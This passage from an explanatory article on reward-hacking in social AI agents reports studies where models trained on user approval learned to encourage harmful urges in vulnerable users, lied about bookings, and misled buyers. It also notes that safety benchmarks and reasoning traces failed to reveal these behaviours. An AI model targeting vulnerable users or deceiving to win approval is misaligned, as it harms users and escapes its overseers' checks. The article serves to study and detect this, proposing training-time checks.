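In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users disapprove of harmful encouragement. A short background description contained hints about whether each user was independent or easily led. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful urges only in them. It also did this when the description didn't call these users gullible.

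A calculation with made-up numbers shows why such a small group is enough to make manipulation raise the average reward. Suppose honest advice earns a reward of 0.8 from sensible users and 0.3 from vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns 0.2 and 0.9. If 2% of users are vulnerable, honesty towards everyone averages 0.790 and encouragement for everyone averages 0.214. Being honest with sensible users and encouraging vulnerable ones averages 0.802. This policy gains only 0.012 over honesty towards everyone, but it harms every vulnerable user.

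Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harm in the therapy setting only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence. The second was using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it made the model switch from lying about the booking to discouraging the user from travelling. The model had learned from borderline conversations that still earned approval after the obvious cases were removed.

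Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity showed little change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because the model nearly always presented the harmful advice there as good for the user.

The model gave only one or two replies in each of these conversations. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and caused no more harm than training on the short conversations. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of rewarding approval. It does not show that longer conversations make manipulation worse, though Williams and colleagues expect better long-horizon methods to make it worse. The users were simulated, so the results show what a model learns if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many people do.

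### Which models and settings are most at risk

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these experiments with GRPO and 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. They measured targeting as the difference in average harm between the two groups:

$$\text{gap} = \text{harm}_{\text{vulnerable}} - \text{harm}_{\text{other}}$$

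The table shows how this gap correlates with a model's size and with its safety score on a sycophancy benchmark before training. A negative number means that larger models, or those with better benchmark scores, targeted vulnerable users less.

| Setting | Model size | Sycophancy benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Advice on harmful actions | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

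Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more harmful in the other two. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference between therapy and advice to the model's instructions and the way users wrote. The therapy prompt made the model a therapist and openly described the user's vulnerability, and larger models responded with more care. In the advice setting, the model had to infer from a user's tone that they wanted validation, and larger models were better at inferring this and used it.

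Safety training offered some protection, because GRPO has little to reinforce in a model that almost never encourages drug use. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted vulnerable users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did. But the protection was hard to assess in advance. Three of the Qwen models started with no gap, and one of them, a 4-billion-parameter model, ended up worse than the two smallest.

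Asking the user a question also raised the reward in the therapy and advice settings. A policy can therefore earn approval by asking questions, without any manipulation, but it could overuse them, as Baldo and colleagues' assistant did.

### Evidence from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

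The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and trusted the positive results. This is the closest real case to Williams and colleagues' experiment, although several things changed at once and OpenAI doesn't report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even 2% of them would be 10 million people.

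Approval can also be misleading in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Ratings were lower where users appeared to have acted on the advice. This suggests that a rating collected a week later would make a better reward than an immediate one, though collecting it would take longer and fewer users would respond.

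Even careful tests with people can miss deception if they measure only preference. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write single messages that simulated audiences preferred, such as sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Human readers also chose one trained model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But the same training raised the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.28% to 2.60%, only about three more in a thousand. The largest reported increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. This is the paper's headline increase of 188.6%. Disinformation fell in the other model's posts, so the harm was less consistent than one would expect from the headline figure.

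### Where persuasion becomes deception

Checking whether a social agent influenced someone is too imprecise a test for manipulation, because influencing the counterpart is often the agent's assigned goal. Someone selling a chair may reasonably keep their lowest acceptable price private and emphasise the chair's good points. The seller deceives the buyer by making them believe something false that matters to their decision.

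Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turn this idea into a measure called belief misalignment:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists each fact as 1 if true and 0 if false, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before the conversation and after the speaker's $n$ utterances. The bars denote the sum of the errors over all the facts. A language model estimates the beliefs from the dialogue. On 60 dialogues, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings of deception, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements.

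Consider a chair with a repaired leg. The buyer starts out 70% sure that the leg has never been damaged.

| What the seller says about the leg | Buyer's belief that it is undamaged (invented) | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the repair | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0 |
| "Nobody has ever complained about it", which is true | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| "It has never been repaired" | 0.98 | +0.28 |

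Counting false statements would catch only the last row. Belief misalignment also catches the true but misleading remark in the row above. It treats silence as neutral, a choice the designer should make deliberately. If the seller has a duty to disclose the repair, the reward should penalise the buyer's final error instead of the change in that error.

As a reward, the printed formula has two weaknesses. Dividing by $n$ means that a seller who misleads the buyer and then chats for longer gets a lower deception score. Adding up the errors also lets honesty about one fact cancel a lie about another. A reward for an agent with an assigned goal could avoid both problems:

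$$R = G - \lambda \sum_{i \in M} \max\big(0,\ e_i^{\text{end}} - e_i^{\text{start}}\big)$$

$G$ is the goal score, $M$ is the set of facts the counterpart is entitled to rely on, $e_i$ is the error in the counterpart's belief about fact $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent's lowest price and its character's secret are not in $M$, so the agent can keep them private without losing reward.

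Abdulhai and colleagues tested their measure as a reward in a task where a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| PPO against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced deception by 77.6% but also lowered the task reward by about a quarter. Imitating filtered dialogues achieved almost two-thirds of that reduction with almost no loss of task reward. The table labels the PPO version only as minimising deception, so training that rewards both honesty and the task might not lower the task reward as much.

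Ordinary instruction tuning is no substitute for such a reward. In the same house task, it raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 0.20 to 0.67. It made the model less deceptive when the task was to give nutrition advice, possibly because accurate facts help with health advice but can make a sale harder.

Belief misalignment misses some kinds of manipulation. An agent can encourage someone to relapse into drug use, or make a counterpart feel guilty until they agree, without saying anything false. Catching these cases requires measuring how the person fares afterwards or how much pressure the agent applied.

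### Are richer rewards and safety tests enough?

One response to these cases is to add whatever each reward left out. Yu and colleagues argue that rewarding several dimensions makes a policy less likely to exploit any one of them. Penalties kept Baldo and colleagues' assistant improving for longer, and a deception reward made Abdulhai and colleagues' seller much more honest. OpenAI has added sycophancy tests to its release process. On this view, a broad reward and a good set of safety tests would catch most problems before release.

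But a richer reward is still fixed, and training pushes the model to exploit whatever it misses. Filtering out lies led Williams and colleagues' model to discourage bookings, and retraining the reward model led Baldo and colleagues' policy to find new ways to game it. Even Dynalize can add a penalty only after a bad behavior has appeared. Safety tests have a different weakness. They usually sample situations unlike those in which the model learned to misbehave, so a model that manipulates one user in fifty will pass a benchmark that includes no users of that kind.

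Richer rewards are still worth using, since they reduced the harm in most of these experiments. But once a measure is part of the reward, developers can't use it to check whether the policy is gaming it, so they have to keep some measures out of training. They also have to test the policy on the kinds of users and tasks it trained on.

### Six checks to run during training

Developers can run these checks on several checkpoints, plot the results next to the training reward, and stop training at the point where the two diverge.

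1. Score the conversations with a judge that played no part in training, preferably a stronger one from a different developer. This would have caught the decline in Baldo and colleagues' counselling assistant and probably the monologues in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. It would not have caught the false booking confirmations unless the judge could see the tool's error messages.

2. Test with a simulator that the policy has never practised with. The agents in *LOGIGEN* faced the same simulated customer in training and testing, so this check would show how much of their improvement carries over to another one. A simulator trained on real users' messages is a better choice than a second role-playing model, which may be cooperative in the same ways.

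3. Compare replies of similar length, or give both agents the same word limit. The monologues in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment would have lost most of their advantage. This check would also show how much of Sotopia-RL's improvement depends on its much longer utterances.

4. Report results separately for each type of user, with enough vulnerable users to measure harm reliably. In Williams and colleagues' 2% setting, a model that harmed every vulnerable user would have an overall harm rate of only 2%, but a rate of 100% in that group. The test should include users who reveal their vulnerability only through tone, because larger models learned to exploit exactly that.

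5. Score honesty and secrecy separately, and don't average them with goal completion. An honesty score would have caught the lies about bookings and the misleading sales pitches that people preferred. A secrecy score reveals the leaks that Sotopia-RL's overall score hid. For an agent with a private goal, the developer should write down in advance which facts it may withhold and which it must not misrepresent.

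6. Have people read the highest-reward episodes, with the tool logs and the true facts beside them. Ten replies from the counselling assistant would have been enough to notice how many began with "Okay". Random reading is much weaker against targeted harm, since a sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2%. The readers also need the authority to delay a release, which OpenAI's testers lacked when they noticed that something was off.
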